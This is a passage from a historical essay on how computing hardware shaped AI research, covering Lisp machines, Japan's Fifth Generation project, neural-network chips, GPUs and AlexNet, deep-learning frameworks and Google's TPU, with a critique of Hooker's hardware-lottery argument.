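Most AI researchers of the 1970s and early 1980s wrote symbolic programs, often collections of rules such as "if the patient has these symptoms, suspect this infection". They wrote them in Lisp or Prolog, languages suited to manipulating symbols and logical statements. Lisp was slow on ordinary computers because it checked every operation for exceptions. Withington's *The Lisp Machine* gives the example of adding 2,147,483,647 to itself. C could return −2 because the sum did not fit in the space reserved for it, while Lisp returned the correct 4,294,967,294.

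Lisp machines, which companies began selling around 1980, checked data types in hardware. In the 3600 computers from Symbolics, the best-known maker, every word of memory carried extra bits, called tags, that recorded what type of data it held. The processor read the tags as it worked, so checking types took almost no time. The hardware also helped find memory that a program had finished with, and it passed unusual cases, like a sum too big for one word, to a software routine.

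Companies bought Lisp machines hoping to analyse stock trades, interpret seismological data, schedule airlines and evaluate loans. The first models cost $150,000, and the last were $10,000 boards that fitted inside an Apple Macintosh. By 1991 only Symbolics was still trying to sell Lisp workstations, and it had shrunk to about a sixth of its peak size. According to Withington, the market was too small to pay for the newest manufacturing methods, so Lisp machines always lagged a few generations behind mass-produced computers. Those computers now used RISC processors, which run simple instructions very fast, and better compilers did in software much of what the Lisp machines' special circuits had done.

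Withington, who worked for Symbolics, adds that even companies selling Lisp for RISC computers admitted that Lisp machines still matched or beat those computers on Lisp benchmarks. If so, the design was good enough for a chip several generations old to keep up with new ones. But few customers would pay extra for similar Lisp performance when an ordinary workstation also ran everything else.

Japan tried something similar on a national scale with the Fifth Generation project, which ran from 1982 to 1992 with about 100 young engineers. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts its cost at ¥54.15 billion ($417 million). The project's planners expected logical inference from stored knowledge to become the central function of computers. According to *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, they wanted to combine logic programming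 with parallel processing. The engineers therefore designed several Parallel Inference Machines, which performed about 100 million logical inferences per second.

In *ICOT Evaluation Report*, Tick (1992) notes that most foreign assessments of the FGCS project called its vision a success and its lack of commercially competitive hardware the main failure. RISC processors had improved every year while the project's engineers worked. Tick, a former visiting researcher at ICOT, thought outsiders overlooked the generation of computer scientists the project had trained. In *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, Tärnlund admired the machine but thought the project could also have justified using more off-the-shelf hardware.

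Hooker suggests that symbolic AI stayed popular partly because it fitted the available languages and hardware. This is convincing for the languages but less so for the hardware, since people built Lisp machines because Lisp ran badly on conventional computers. Cheap workstations later ran Lisp well, yet symbolic AI lost ground in the same years, so slow machines cannot explain its decline. Withington reports a widespread view that AI's promoters had oversold it. Faster computers also didn't reduce the work of writing and maintaining thousands of rules by hand.

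### Neural networks on parallel computers

Backpropagation became widely known in 1986. Three years later LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs used it to train a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Weights that detect a vertical stroke can therefore detect it anywhere in the image, and the network needs far fewer weights. Training the network to read handwritten digits took three days on a Sun workstation.

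Much faster machines existed. In *An Efficient Implementation of the Back-propagation Algorithm on the Connection Machine CM-2*, Zhang, Mckenna and colleagues compared speeds in connections per second, counting one multiplication and one addition as one connection.

| Computer | Type | Million connections per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Connection Machine CM-2 | 65,536 simple processors | 180 |
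| Cray X-MP | supercomputer | 50 |
| Convex C-1 | small supercomputer | 3.6 |
| Sun 3 | workstation | 0.25 |
| Symbolics 3600 | Lisp machine | 0.035 |

The Lisp machine ran neural networks at a seventh of the speed of an ordinary workstation. Its tags and memory management were useless for long runs of plain arithmetic, so a laboratory equipped for symbolic AI had a poor machine for trying neural networks.

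The Connection Machine, from the American company Thinking Machines, had processors that handled one bit at a time, with a floating-point unit for every 32 of them. Zhang and colleagues gave each processor one neuron from each layer and the weights leading into it. A processor multiplied an input by a weight, added the product to a running total and passed the input to its neighbour. Every total was complete after as many rounds as there were neurons in a layer. Communication took only a third of the time. The researchers filled the rest of the machine with copies of the network working on different examples. They ran this on 4,096 processors and projected the 180 million figure for the full machine from that run. The figure covers only the forward pass. For training, they projected 40 million weight updates per second.

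Hooker groups the Connection Machine with the Japanese project and the Ring Array Processor, a machine built in Berkeley, as designs that favoured logic programming and suited neural networks poorly. This is right about the Japanese project but wrong about the Ring Array Processor, which its designers described in their paper's title as a peripheral for "connectionist applications", meaning neural networks. It is partly right about the Connection Machine. Users could program the machine in Lisp, but also in C and Fortran, and *Connection Machine Model CM-2 Technical Summary* (1987) describes a machine for applying one operation to many pieces of data at once, which is what a neural network needs. The first version, the CM-1, fits Hooker's description better. Witbrock and Zagha (1989), in *An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11, a Large SIMD Parallel Computer*, list a CM-1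 with 16,384 processors at 2.6 million connections per second in training, only slightly faster than the Convex at 1.8 million. They list the CM-2 at 40 million with Zhang's program and estimated that another team's program ran at 400 to 650 million on the same machine, a speedup of ten times or more from better software alone.

Witbrock had been training recurrent networks for speech recognition on a Convex computer, where a run took about a week. Witbrock and Zagha used GF11, an experimental IBM computer with 566 processors that all carried out the same instruction at the same time. Each processor held a copy of the network and worked through its own share of the examples. With the 356 processors then working, GF11 trained at 901 million connections per second, 500 times as fast as the Convex, so a week-long run would take about 20 minutes.

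GF11 reached this speed only with a different training method. Its processors had to pool their corrections, so Witbrock and Zagha updated the weights once per pass through all 12,022 examples of their test task, learning to pronounce English text. Other researchers had learned the task in 10 passes by updating after each example, for a total of about 120,000 updates, whereas 10 passes on GF11 produced only 10. Witbrock and Zagha estimated that updating after every 512 examples would cut the speed of 512 processors from 1,231 million to about 180 million connections per second. They expected GF11 to need more passes than competing machines on this task, and thought it might take longer overall. In Witbrock's own trials with speech, pooled updates had worked better.

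The same restriction would have applied even more strongly to the LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. An LSTM's steps must run in order, so a machine like GF11 could speed it up only by processing many sequences at once. Few researchers had such a machine by then. Only one GF11 was built, and Thinking Machines had gone bankrupt after losing its funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency.

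### Neural-network chips

Bell Labs tried to put the parallel arithmetic on a single chip instead. ANNA, from 1991, stored 4,096 weights as electric charges on capacitors and multiplied and added using analogue currents, which take much less space than digital circuits. Säckinger, Boser and Jackel, in *A Neurocomputer Board Based on the ANNA Neural Network Chip*, report that it stored weights with 6 bits of precision and neuron outputs with 3. This low precision raised the digit recogniser's error rate only from 4.9 per cent at full precision to 5.3 per cent on the chip, and retraining removed the difference. Säckinger, Boser and colleagues (1992), in *Application of the ANNA neural network chip to high-speed character recognition*, give the chip's speed as 1,000 characters per second.

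LeCun recalls that the ANNA chip ran a realistic network about 500 times faster than the best workstations. The gain was smaller in a complete system, where a circuit board combining ANNA with a digital signal processor (DSP), a programmable chip for sound and image data, ran 10 to 100 times faster than the DSP alone. The board reached 30 to 400 million connections per second, while LeCun puts ANNA's own capacity at 4 billion. At least 90 per cent of that capacity went unused because the board could not deliver data and instructions fast enough.

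ANNA came close to commercial use in reading envelopes and bank cheques, but AT&T chose software on DSPs instead. Two years after ANNA, engineers could run convolutional networks at the same speed on FPGAs, chips whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure. ANNA also didn't speed up training, the slowest part of research, because it could only run trained networks. Training had to take place on the DSP or another computer.

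Other companies announced even larger speed-ups. Pen-Based Computing (1993) reported a claim by Intel and its partner Nestor that their Ni1000 chip could recognise up to 10,000 characters per second, against 10 to 100 for typical software on a personal computer. Such chips served narrow tasks and did not suit researchers whose methods changed every few months. *Spert-II* explains that the designers of a later accelerator made it easy to program because their speech algorithms "constantly change".

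### Racing a processor that keeps doubling

A special chip had to beat the CPUs on sale when it was finished, and those were much faster than the CPUs on sale when its designers began. Suppose a design is 10 times as fast as today's CPU, takes three years to build, and CPUs double in speed every 18 months. During construction CPUs double twice and become 4 times as fast, so the chip launches with a lead of 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5. For an initial advantage L, the number of years the lead lasts after launch is

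1.5 × log₂(L) − 3.

With an initial advantage of L = 10, this is 1.98, so CPUs catch up after about two years. Doubling L to 20 adds only 18 months.

The assumption about CPUs is slightly generous. Processor performance grew by 52 per cent a year from 1985 to 2003, doubling about every 20 months, according to figures from the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson reproduced by the design-software company Cadence. Growth then slowed sharply. The table applies each rate to the same tenfold design and three years of work.

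| CPU improvement per year | Lead at launch | Years until CPUs catch up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 52% (1985–2003) | 2.8 times | 2.5 |
| 23% (2003–2011) | 5.4 times | 8 |
| 10% (after 2011) | 7.5 times | 21 |

Hooker traces this race to Gordon Moore's forecast about transistors. The essay's text dates Moore's article to 1969, but its reference gives the correct year, 1965. Moore forecast the number of components on a chip, and CPU designers still had to turn the extra components into speed. The table shows how much smaller their speed gains were after 2003.

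A two-year lead might still have been profitable if many people had bought the chip, but designing a chip costs about as much for a thousand units as for a million. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) models how large a speed-up justifies a specialised chip. For a market of about 83,000 processors, the chip had to be 100 times as fast as a general-purpose one in 2000–2004, but only twice as fast in 2008–2013, according to The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers Is Ending* (2019). Thompson and Spanuth also estimated that adapting existing software would cost $11 per line, or $11 million for a million-line program. A Lisp machine or a neural-network chip of the 1980s had a small market and fast-improving competitors, which is the worst case in this model.

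ANNA fits this pattern less well, because at 500 times the speed of a workstation it should have kept its lead for more than 13 years. It lost out because the rest of the board supplied data slowly, its unusual analogue design was hard to bring to market, and other programmable chips improved faster than workstations did. LeCun concludes that a whole system's performance matters much more than a chip's raw speed.

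### Support vector machines

In the mid-1990s many machine-learning researchers moved to support vector machines, which Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik had developed at Bell Labs. Given examples of two classes, the program looks for the boundary with the widest gap on either side. Only the examples nearest the boundary, the support vectors, determine where it lies. To draw a curved boundary, the program compares pairs of examples using a similarity function that the researcher chooses.

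For given settings, a support vector machine has one best boundary between classes, and its training program reliably finds it. A neural network's result depends on its random starting weights and on several settings that researchers learned to choose by experience, so support vector machines were easier to use and their results were easier to repeat. They also suited workstations, because a popular training procedure from 1998 adjusts two examples at a time, which takes little memory and keeps a single fast processor busy.

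Support vector machines also suited small datasets. They compare pairs of examples, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of examples. A workstation could compute the roughly 49 million pairs from 7,000 examples as needed, but a million examples make a trillion pairs. On 60,000 handwritten digits, a standard test of the time, a support vector machine made about 1.1 per cent errors and LeCun's convolutional network 0.95 per cent. In 1998, the support vector machine was therefore only slightly less accurate, needed much less tuning and required no knowledge of images. It was a sensible choice for the problems people had, but these results did not show what would happen with a hundred times more data.

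### Computers, data or missing techniques

Hooker argues that neural networks waited about three decades largely because of unsuitable hardware, and that CPUs made it impossible to train networks with several layers. In MIT Technology Review's *The next AI explosion will be defined by the chips we build* (2019), Bill Dally also credits hardware for the later success of neural networks, though he is chief scientist at NVIDIA, which sold that hardware. Hooker's "impossible" is too strong, because the 1989 network had several layers and learned on a workstation. LeCun reports that by the late 1990s his team's system read 10 to 20 per cent of all bank cheques in the United States. CPUs did rule out much larger networks. A typical research workstation managed about 10 million floating-point operations per second, and even a simple convolutional network could take weeks to train.

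LeCun also blames computers, but he adds the shortage of data and software. Before the internet, large labelled datasets existed for only a few tasks, such as handwriting and speech, and neural networks did well on those tasks. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues trained their 1989 system on 7,291 handwritten digits and 2,549 printed ones. Hooker writes that Lisp was cumbersome for neural networks and that researchers had no suitable language until Matlab in 1992. But in 1987 LeCun and Léon Bottou had begun a neural-network simulator that was controlled through their own dialect of Lisp and had many of the ideas of a modern framework. Outsiders could not freely use it until 2002, when few people were still interested. Companies' practice of keeping their code to themselves was a bigger obstacle than the language.

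Some training techniques were also missing. Neurons then usually applied the sigmoid to their sums, an S-shaped curve whose slope is never more than a quarter. The backward pass multiplies the error signal by this slope at every layer, so after ten layers the slopes alone shrink it to a millionth or less, and the early layers hardly learn unless large weights compensate. Simpler functions that avoid this problem became standard only after 2009. They needed no new chip, which makes them the best evidence against a purely hardware explanation. But researchers had to find them by experiment, and someone whose runs each take a week on slow hardware can finish only about 50 a year.

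A programmer's 2022 reconstruction of the 1989 digit network gives a rough idea of how much training techniques, data and computing speed each mattered. The original images were lost, so the programmer used a similar set, with 2,007 digits for testing. The old method misread 82 of them. Later training techniques reduced this to 32 but made training almost four times as long, or nearly 12 days on the 1989 workstation, which would have been practical for the Bell Labs team. Training the old method on seven times as many examples reduced the errors to 54, but required about 30 times as much computation as the original run, or three months on the workstation. For this small task, better techniques would have helped in 1989 even without a faster computer, but more data would have been hard to use.

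A laptop trained the reconstructed network in 90 seconds. One of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs took longer, probably because the network was so small and learned from one example at a time, which left most of the chip idle. To benefit from such a chip in 1989, the Bell Labs team would also have needed a larger network, enough data to train it, and a program that processed many examples at once.

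## Graphics chips, labelled images and the return of neural networks, 2004 to 2012

Computer games gave parallel chips the mass market that neural-network chips such as ANNA had lacked. By the early 2000s most new personal computers could draw three-dimensional scenes on a GPU, and a high-end graphics card cost $200 to $500. Researchers who wanted to use a GPU for other calculations had to write them as graphics operations.

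Games describe every object as a set of triangles. The GPU works out where each corner of a triangle falls on the screen, then works out a colour for each pixel inside it. Early GPUs used fixed formulas for both steps. From about 2001, programmers could replace the formulas with small programs called shaders. A pixel shader runs once for every pixel and can only set the four numbers that make up that pixel's colour. Since no pixel depends on another's result, the GPU can work on them in any order, and on as many at once as its circuits allow.

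### Neural networks drawn as pictures

In *GPU implementation of neural networks*, Oh and Jung (2004) used shaders to find text in images. Their network took a window of 11 by 11 pixels, passed it through a layer of 30 neurons and classified whether the window showed part of a letter. They collected many windows into one matrix and stored it on the card as a texture, normally an image that a game pastes onto a surface. They stored the weights as a second texture, then had the card draw a rectangle covering the whole screen. For the pixel in row i and column j, the shader multiplied row i of the weights by column j of the window matrix, added up the products and stored the sum as a colour. The finished image was the matrix product, and one more drawing pass applied the sigmoid.

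Oh and Jung's neural network ran about 20 times as fast on an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro as on a CPU and gave almost the same answers. Creating the textures took 88 per cent of the GPU's time, so arithmetic had become a small part of the running time. But Oh and Jung used the GPU only to run a network that was already trained, and they give no details of the CPU they compared it with.

Training a neural network is more demanding for a chip than running one. In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005), Steinkraus, Buck and Simard used about 20 shaders to train a two-layer network on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits. An ATI card trained their largest network seven times as fast as the CPU, but its 24-bit numbers could not register changes smaller than about one part in 100,000 of a weight, and the resulting network made twice as many errors as the one trained on the CPU.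 An NVIDIA GeForce 6800 Ultra, which used 32-bit numbers, matched the CPU's accuracy at 3.3 times its speed. Intel's tuned library made the same CPU 2.2 times as fast, which reduced the GPU's advantage to about 1.5 times. For a network a fifth of the size, the CPU with Intel's library was faster than the GPU.

A year later, *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, by Chellapilla, Puri and Simard, reported similar results for convolutional networks. They copied every patch of the image into its own row of a large matrix, so that a single matrix multiplication applied all the filters (the small sets of shared weights) at every position. With filters 5 pixels square, this stores most pixels 25 times, but standard libraries multiply matrices so efficiently that the rearrangement still saves time. On character recognition, it made the networks 2.4 to 3.0 times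 as fast on a CPU, while pixel shaders on a GPU made them 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast.

These gains were hardly worth the trouble of writing shaders, but Steinkraus and colleagues expected them to grow. They wrote that dedicated hardware for machine learning "typically ends up in disaster", and one of them had seen this happen with analogue chips. A neural-network chip of the 1990s lost its speed advantage as CPUs improved. A GPU program, by contrast, became faster with each new card, because new cards could run existing code, and the latest generation had doubled its speed. Gamers paid for the development of the cards.

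The three had also considered using the GPU for support vector machines, decision trees and several other methods. They rejected those methods because of the number of memory accesses required, and chose neural networks because they suited the chip. This is a clear example of what Hooker called the hardware lottery 15 years later.

### CUDA and networks with millions of weights

In 2007 NVIDIA introduced CUDA, a C-like language for general calculations on its GPUs. In *Neural Network Implementation using CUDA and OpenMP* (2008), Jung and two new colleagues explained that programmers no longer had to know computer graphics, as they had with shader languages. CUDA also let a group of threads share a small, fast memory and wait for one another. Pixels could not share results, so Steinkraus and colleagues had needed several drawing passes to add up one long sum.

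Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, used CUDA to train deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time from unlabelled examples. Their NVIDIA GTX 280, a gaming card with 240 cores, was 12 to 72 times as fast as a dual-core CPU. This is a much stronger result than those of 2005 and 2006 because the CPU was running a well-tuned library. The speedup was greatest for the largest networks. For one with 45 million weights, the GPU processed a million examples in 29 minutes, while the CPU needed more than a day. Raina and colleagues could train a deep belief network with 100 million weights in about a day, whereas those in earlier papers had 1.6 to 3.8 million.

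For Raina and colleagues, the main challenge was to redesign learning algorithms to fit the graphics chip. Copying data between the graphics card and the computer's main memory was slow, so they kept all the weights on the card and sent the examples in large groups. A network that examined an image in overlapping patches ran only about 10 times as fast as on the CPU, because it needed many small matrix multiplications instead of a few large ones.

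Speed alone did not make a network accurate. In April 2009 Alex Krizhevsky, a student at the University of Toronto, wrote a CUDA program for convolutional networks as a project. Krizhevsky (2009) reports in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA* that convolutions ran 125 to 150 times as fast on a GPU as on a CPU. His single-layer convolutional network trained in 20 minutes on small photographs of ten kinds of object. It identified the object correctly 58 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for the best of his other methods. That score alone gave little reason to continue with convolutional networks. Krizhevsky had also changed his design to suit the chip. Each filter should have produced 33 by 33 outputs, but he used 32 by 32 because "GPUs are more fond of numbers like 32 than 33".

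In *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*, Scherer and Behnke (2009) also made training about a hundred times as fast, and pointed out that this made it feasible to use high-resolution photographs.

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, tested how well plain backpropagation from the 1980s could perform on a GPU. They trained ordinary networks, without convolution, on MNIST. A GTX 280 ran the forward and backward passes 40 times as fast as the CPU. Their best network, with 12 million weights, took 114.5 hours to train and would have taken about six months on the CPU. It misclassified 35 of the 10,000 test digits, compared with 39 for the best published method. They concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

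A difference of four digits could be luck. The team's other networks are better evidence, because errors mostly fell as networks grew, from 49 with 1.3 million weights to 35 with 12.1 million. The one exception was a network with many small layers and 8.9 million weights, which made 44 errors, while one with 6.7 million made 41. The method also used a more recent technique, from 2003. Before each pass through the training set, the program stretched, rotated and distorted every digit, so the network almost never trained on the same image twice. The GPU's speed thus helped make up for a shortage of data.

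In 2011 the team combined several such networks and reduced the error rate to 0.31 per cent (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, 2011). The same year they turned to convolutional networks. Earlier GPU programs for convolutional networks had fixed the network's layout to suit the chip, but the team's program let researchers change the layout freely. *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reports the best published results on three standard tests. On Krizhevsky's images of ten kinds of object, the new networks had an error rate of 19.5 per cent, less than half that of his own networks two years before.

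### Photographs and people to label them

Distorting a handwritten 7 gives another plausible 7, but a network cannot learn what other dogs look like from distorted copies of ten dog photographs. It needs more photographs, and somebody has to label them. As Krizhevsky (2009) explains in *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*, groups at MIT and New York University had already collected millions of small colour pictures from the web, but these had no reliable labels. Labelled collections typically held tens of thousands of images.

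Researchers at Princeton introduced ImageNet in 2009, and it grew to more than 15 million labelled photographs in about 22,000 categories. They took the pictures from the web and paid people to label them through Mechanical Turk, a website that Amazon had opened in 2005 for small paid tasks. If three people each looked at every photograph for two seconds, 15 million photographs would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person, not counting rejected pictures. But no label depended on any other, so thousands of people could share the work, much as the cores of a GPU share a matrix multiplication. A laboratory in 1995 would not have had the photographs or an easy way to hire the people.

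From 2010, ImageNet's organisers ran an annual contest with 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. The usual measure was the top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. The best entry in 2010 had a top-5 error of 28.2 per cent and did not use a deep neural network.

### Eight layers on two gaming cards

Krizhevsky entered the 2012 contest with his supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, and Ilya Sutskever. Their entry had a top-5 error of 15.3 per cent, and the runner-up had 26.2 per cent. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the network, now known as AlexNet. It had 60 million weights in eight layers, five of them convolutional. Training took five to six days on two NVIDIA GTX 580 gaming cards. The paper gives no CPU training time for comparison, but if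 a CPU were 40 times slower, the ratio Cireşan's team had measured, one training run would have taken about seven months.

Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so Krizhevsky and colleagues put half of the neurons on each card. Because exchanging data between cards takes time, they let the halves communicate only at certain layers. The first layer had 96 filters, 48 on each card, and each filter in the second layer received results only from the 48 on its own card. This division was a response to the limits of the cards and is not needed for processing photographs. Lecture notes from Imperial College London explain that the reason for the two parallel rows in the diagram of AlexNet is "mostly historical".

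The memory limit probably had as much to do with the software as with the card. AlexNet's weights took up 240 megabytes as 32-bit numbers. Training also stored a correction and a running average of past corrections for each weight, which brought the total to 720 megabytes. The neurons' outputs and error signals for a batch of 128 images added about 670 more, for a total of roughly 1.4 gigabytes, less than half of one card's memory. Later software did train AlexNet in about 1.1 gigabytes. The kernels of 2012 presumably needed a lot of extra working space, and with better ones the network might not have been split into two halves.

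### Sixteen thousand cores or twelve GPUs

Google had meanwhile tried to train large networks without GPUs. Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained a network on unlabelled frames from 10 million YouTube videos and described it in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), which they presented at a conference in 2012. After training, they looked for single neurons that responded to particular objects. One distinguished faces from other images with 81.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 64.8 per cent for always answering "no face". Another responded to the faces of cats, which made the experiment famous.

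Andrew Ng, who had worked on GPUs with Raina, was also on the Google team. The next year, at Stanford, he helped repeat the experiment on GPUs. Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, used three servers, each with four NVIDIA GTX 680 cards and two quad-core CPUs.

| | Le and colleagues | Coates and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines | 1,000 | 3 |
| Processors | 16,000 CPU cores | 12 GPUs, 24 CPU cores |
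| Weights | 1 billion | 1.8 billion |
| Training time | 3 days | about 2 days |
| Accuracy of best face neuron | 81.7% | 88.2% |

Hooker writes that the repeat used two CPU cores and four GPUs. That is probably the count for one of the three servers, with its two processors mistaken for two cores.

The GPUs won with what was probably less computing power than Google's cluster. Coates and colleagues put each card at about 1 teraflop, or 12 teraflops in total. If each of Google's cores managed only 10 billion floating-point operations per second, a modest figure for the time, the cluster had 160 teraflops, about 13 times as much. Much of that capacity must have been idle or busy with work that the GPU version avoided. Google had spread each copy of the neural network over 169 machines, which constantly had to exchange results. Coates and colleagues calculated that an ordinary office network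 would take at least 8 seconds to send the weights of even a neural network small enough for one GPU, while the GPU needed only milliseconds to process an image. They bought much faster connections for their own system, which also needed far fewer of them.

In Google's neural network, each neuron took input from a small patch of the image through its own weights. The first GPU program for this design reached 300 gigaflops on cards capable of more than 1,000. Coates and colleagues then changed the network by grouping neurons into blocks that shared the same patch. This turned the calculation into ordinary matrix multiplications, and the main kernels reached 700 to 890 gigaflops. Because of this change, and because the Stanford team trained the layers one after another instead of together, the higher accuracy on faces is only weak evidence of what GPUs contributed. The reduction in the number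 of machines is too large to be explained by these differences alone, though the faster connections and the redesigned network account for part of it.

Coates and colleagues then used all 16 of their servers to train a network with 11 billion weights. Its best face neuron scored 86.5 per cent, slightly worse than the smaller network's, and its results for cats and human bodies were also worse. Their hardware could now train a larger network than they knew how to use well.

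### Old algorithms and new datasets

Alexander Wissner-Gross, a computer scientist, thinks data limited progress more than ideas did. In *Datasets Over Algorithms* (Edge, 2016), he lists six well-known AI successes and counts how many years before each one its main algorithm and main dataset had appeared.

| Success | Year | Age of algorithm | Age of dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speech recognition | 1994 | 10 | 3 |
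| Deep Blue at chess | 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson at *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet at recognising objects | 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind at Atari games | 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | | 18.2 | 2.7 |

Six cases chosen for their publicity are a weak sample, and all six are successes. A fair test would include datasets that led to nothing for 20 years. The gap between the averages also depends on Wissner-Gross's dating method, which traces each algorithm to its earliest ancestor but often dates a dataset by its latest version. He counts Watson's documents as one year old because they had been updated the year before, although Wikipedia, one of the main sources, was then ten years old. He counts GoogLeNet's algorithm as 25 years old, although its designers had changed the 1989 method a great deal. If he had also dated algorithms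 by their latest version, most of the gap would disappear.

Cause and effect may also run the other way. People tend to build a dataset for a task when they think machines are getting close to doing it, so we would expect a short wait between dataset and success even if something other than a lack of data was holding up progress.

The tally's largest omission is hardware. Deep Blue played on chips that IBM had designed for chess, which Hooker mentions as one of the few tasks prestigious enough to attract corporate money for special machines. AlexNet, which is not on the list, shows how much this omission matters. In 2012 its convolutional algorithm was 23 years old, ImageNet was 3 and the GTX 580 graphics card was 2. By Wissner-Gross's reasoning, the card was the bottleneck because it was the newest of the three.

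### How much each part contributed to AlexNet

Every team in the 2012 contest had the same labelled photographs, but the runner-up still had a top-5 error of 26.2 per cent. On the 2010 test images, older methods had lowered the best error only from 28.2 to 25.7 per cent, while AlexNet reached 17.0. More data therefore did little for existing methods, but AlexNet needed it. Its designers found that 1.2 million images were too few to train its 60 million weights without extra steps to prevent overfitting, the memorising of training examples.

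One step against overfitting was to cut random pieces from each photograph and flip them, which multiplied the number of training images by 2,048, although many were nearly identical. Another was dropout, which Hinton's group had just developed. It switches off a random half of the neurons in a layer for each training example, so that no neuron can rely on particular others. The network overfitted badly without dropout, but using it roughly doubled the number of training steps. The extra steps would have added more than three months to a run on a CPU, but they added less than three days on the two GPUs, which made dropout practical.

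The rectified linear unit, one of the simpler functions that replaced the sigmoid, reduced the amount of computing needed for training. It outputs zero for a negative sum and leaves a positive one unchanged. In one test, a small network using it reached a given training error six times as fast as one whose neurons used an S-shaped curve. If the same ratio held for AlexNet, the older neurons would have needed about a month on the same cards, which is slow but feasible for a single run.

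The winning score also came from more than one network. A single AlexNet had a top-5 error of 18.2 per cent. Averaging five of them reduced the error to 16.4 per cent, and adding two more that had first trained on all 15 million ImageNet photographs reduced it to 15.3. Training the design once therefore accounted for 8 points of the 10.9-point lead over the runner-up. Repeating the training, which takes only computing time, added 1.8 points, and the last 1.1 required both more computing and more data.

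The 8 points can't be divided among the GPUs, the photographs and the techniques against overfitting, because removing any one of the three would have eliminated most of the improvement. The new techniques did affect the timing. CUDA and ImageNet both existed by the time of the 2010 contest, but it took two more years for somebody to combine them with large cards, fast kernels and the right techniques. Still, the techniques were easier to supply than the chips or the photographs. A rectified linear unit takes one line of code and dropout only a few more, and a researcher with a GPU and ImageNet could test either in about a week. Somebody who had thought of both in 1995 would have had to wait more than a decade for the chips and the photographs.

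## Frameworks and accelerators that favoured some methods, 2012 to 2021

In 2012, researchers could add dropout in a few lines of code only if they already had a fast GPU program for convolutional networks, and Krizhevsky had written his own. Over the next five years, universities and companies released software that spared other researchers from writing such programs, and Google and NVIDIA built circuits for the arithmetic that neural networks use most. These tools made the methods that were already succeeding even easier to implement and faster to run, but did much less for methods that relied on other operations.

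### Automatic differentiation and shared kernels

Backpropagation needs a formula for how each weight affects the error. Researchers used to derive this formula by hand for each new kind of layer and then program it, and a mistake could spoil the training without stopping the program. Frameworks with automatic differentiation do the derivation instead. They record the simple operations in a calculation, each of which has a known rule for its slope, and then work backwards through the record, multiplying the slopes.

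Suppose a network with a single weight, w = 3, multiplies it by an input of 2, subtracts the right answer, 5, and squares the result. The forward pass gives 6, then 1, then an error of 1. The backward pass finds the slope of each step in reverse order: 2 for the square, 1 for the subtraction, and 2, the input, for the multiplication. The product of these slopes is 4, so raising w by 0.01 should raise the error by about 0.04, and it does. The same procedure works for millions of weights.

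Theano, from the University of Montreal, offered automatic differentiation before 2012. Torch and Caffe instead supplied ready-made layers with hand-written forward and backward steps. In TensorFlow, which Google released in 2015, researchers described the whole network in advance, and the software derived the backward pass from that description. PyTorch, which Facebook released in 2017, recorded operations as they ran, so researchers could use ordinary loops and conditions and change the network from one example to the next.

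Each operation still needed a good kernel to run fast. Torch, Theano and Caffe each had their own kernels for convolution, and programmers had to retune them whenever NVIDIA changed its chips. *cuDNN* (Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) presented a shared NVIDIA library to replace them. The library covered convolution, softmax, three common activation functions and a few other operations. With cuDNN and NVIDIA's matrix library, researchers could train a standard convolutional network without writing any parallel code.

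cuDNN turns convolutions into matrix multiplications, as Chellapilla's team had done in 2006, but avoids storing most pixels many times over. It assembles small pieces of the enlarged matrix in the chip's own fast memory just before multiplying them. This made Caffe 36 per cent faster on a standard network. The bigger benefit came with the next GPU. On five typical layers, cuDNN reached 23 to 35 per cent of peak speed on NVIDIA's Tesla K40 and 30 to 51 per cent on the newer GTX 980, with no changes to users' code. Researchers who used only the operations in cuDNN got such improvements free. Anyone with an unusual operation had to write a kernel and retune it for each generation of chips.

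### Circuits for multiplying matrices

Google had discussed special chips for its data centres since 2006, but the few programs that could use them could run on spare capacity at almost no cost. In 2013 the company projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, speech recognition with neural networks would double its computing needs. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the chip that followed, the TPU. Google designed, built and installed the first one in 15 months and began using it in 2015. It only ran trained networks, while Google bought GPUs for training.

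The TPU's main component is a grid of 256 by 256 units. Each unit holds one weight, multiplies it by an incoming 8-bit number and adds the product to a sum. The inputs move across the grid from left to right, so the chip reads an input from memory once and uses it in 256 multiplications. The 65,536 units each do two operations 700 million times a second, which gives a peak of 92 trillion operations per second.

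To keep the grid busy, a program had to do about 1,350 multiply-and-add steps for each byte of weights it fetched. Jouppi and colleagues measured six networks, two of each type, that made up 95 per cent of the TPU's work.

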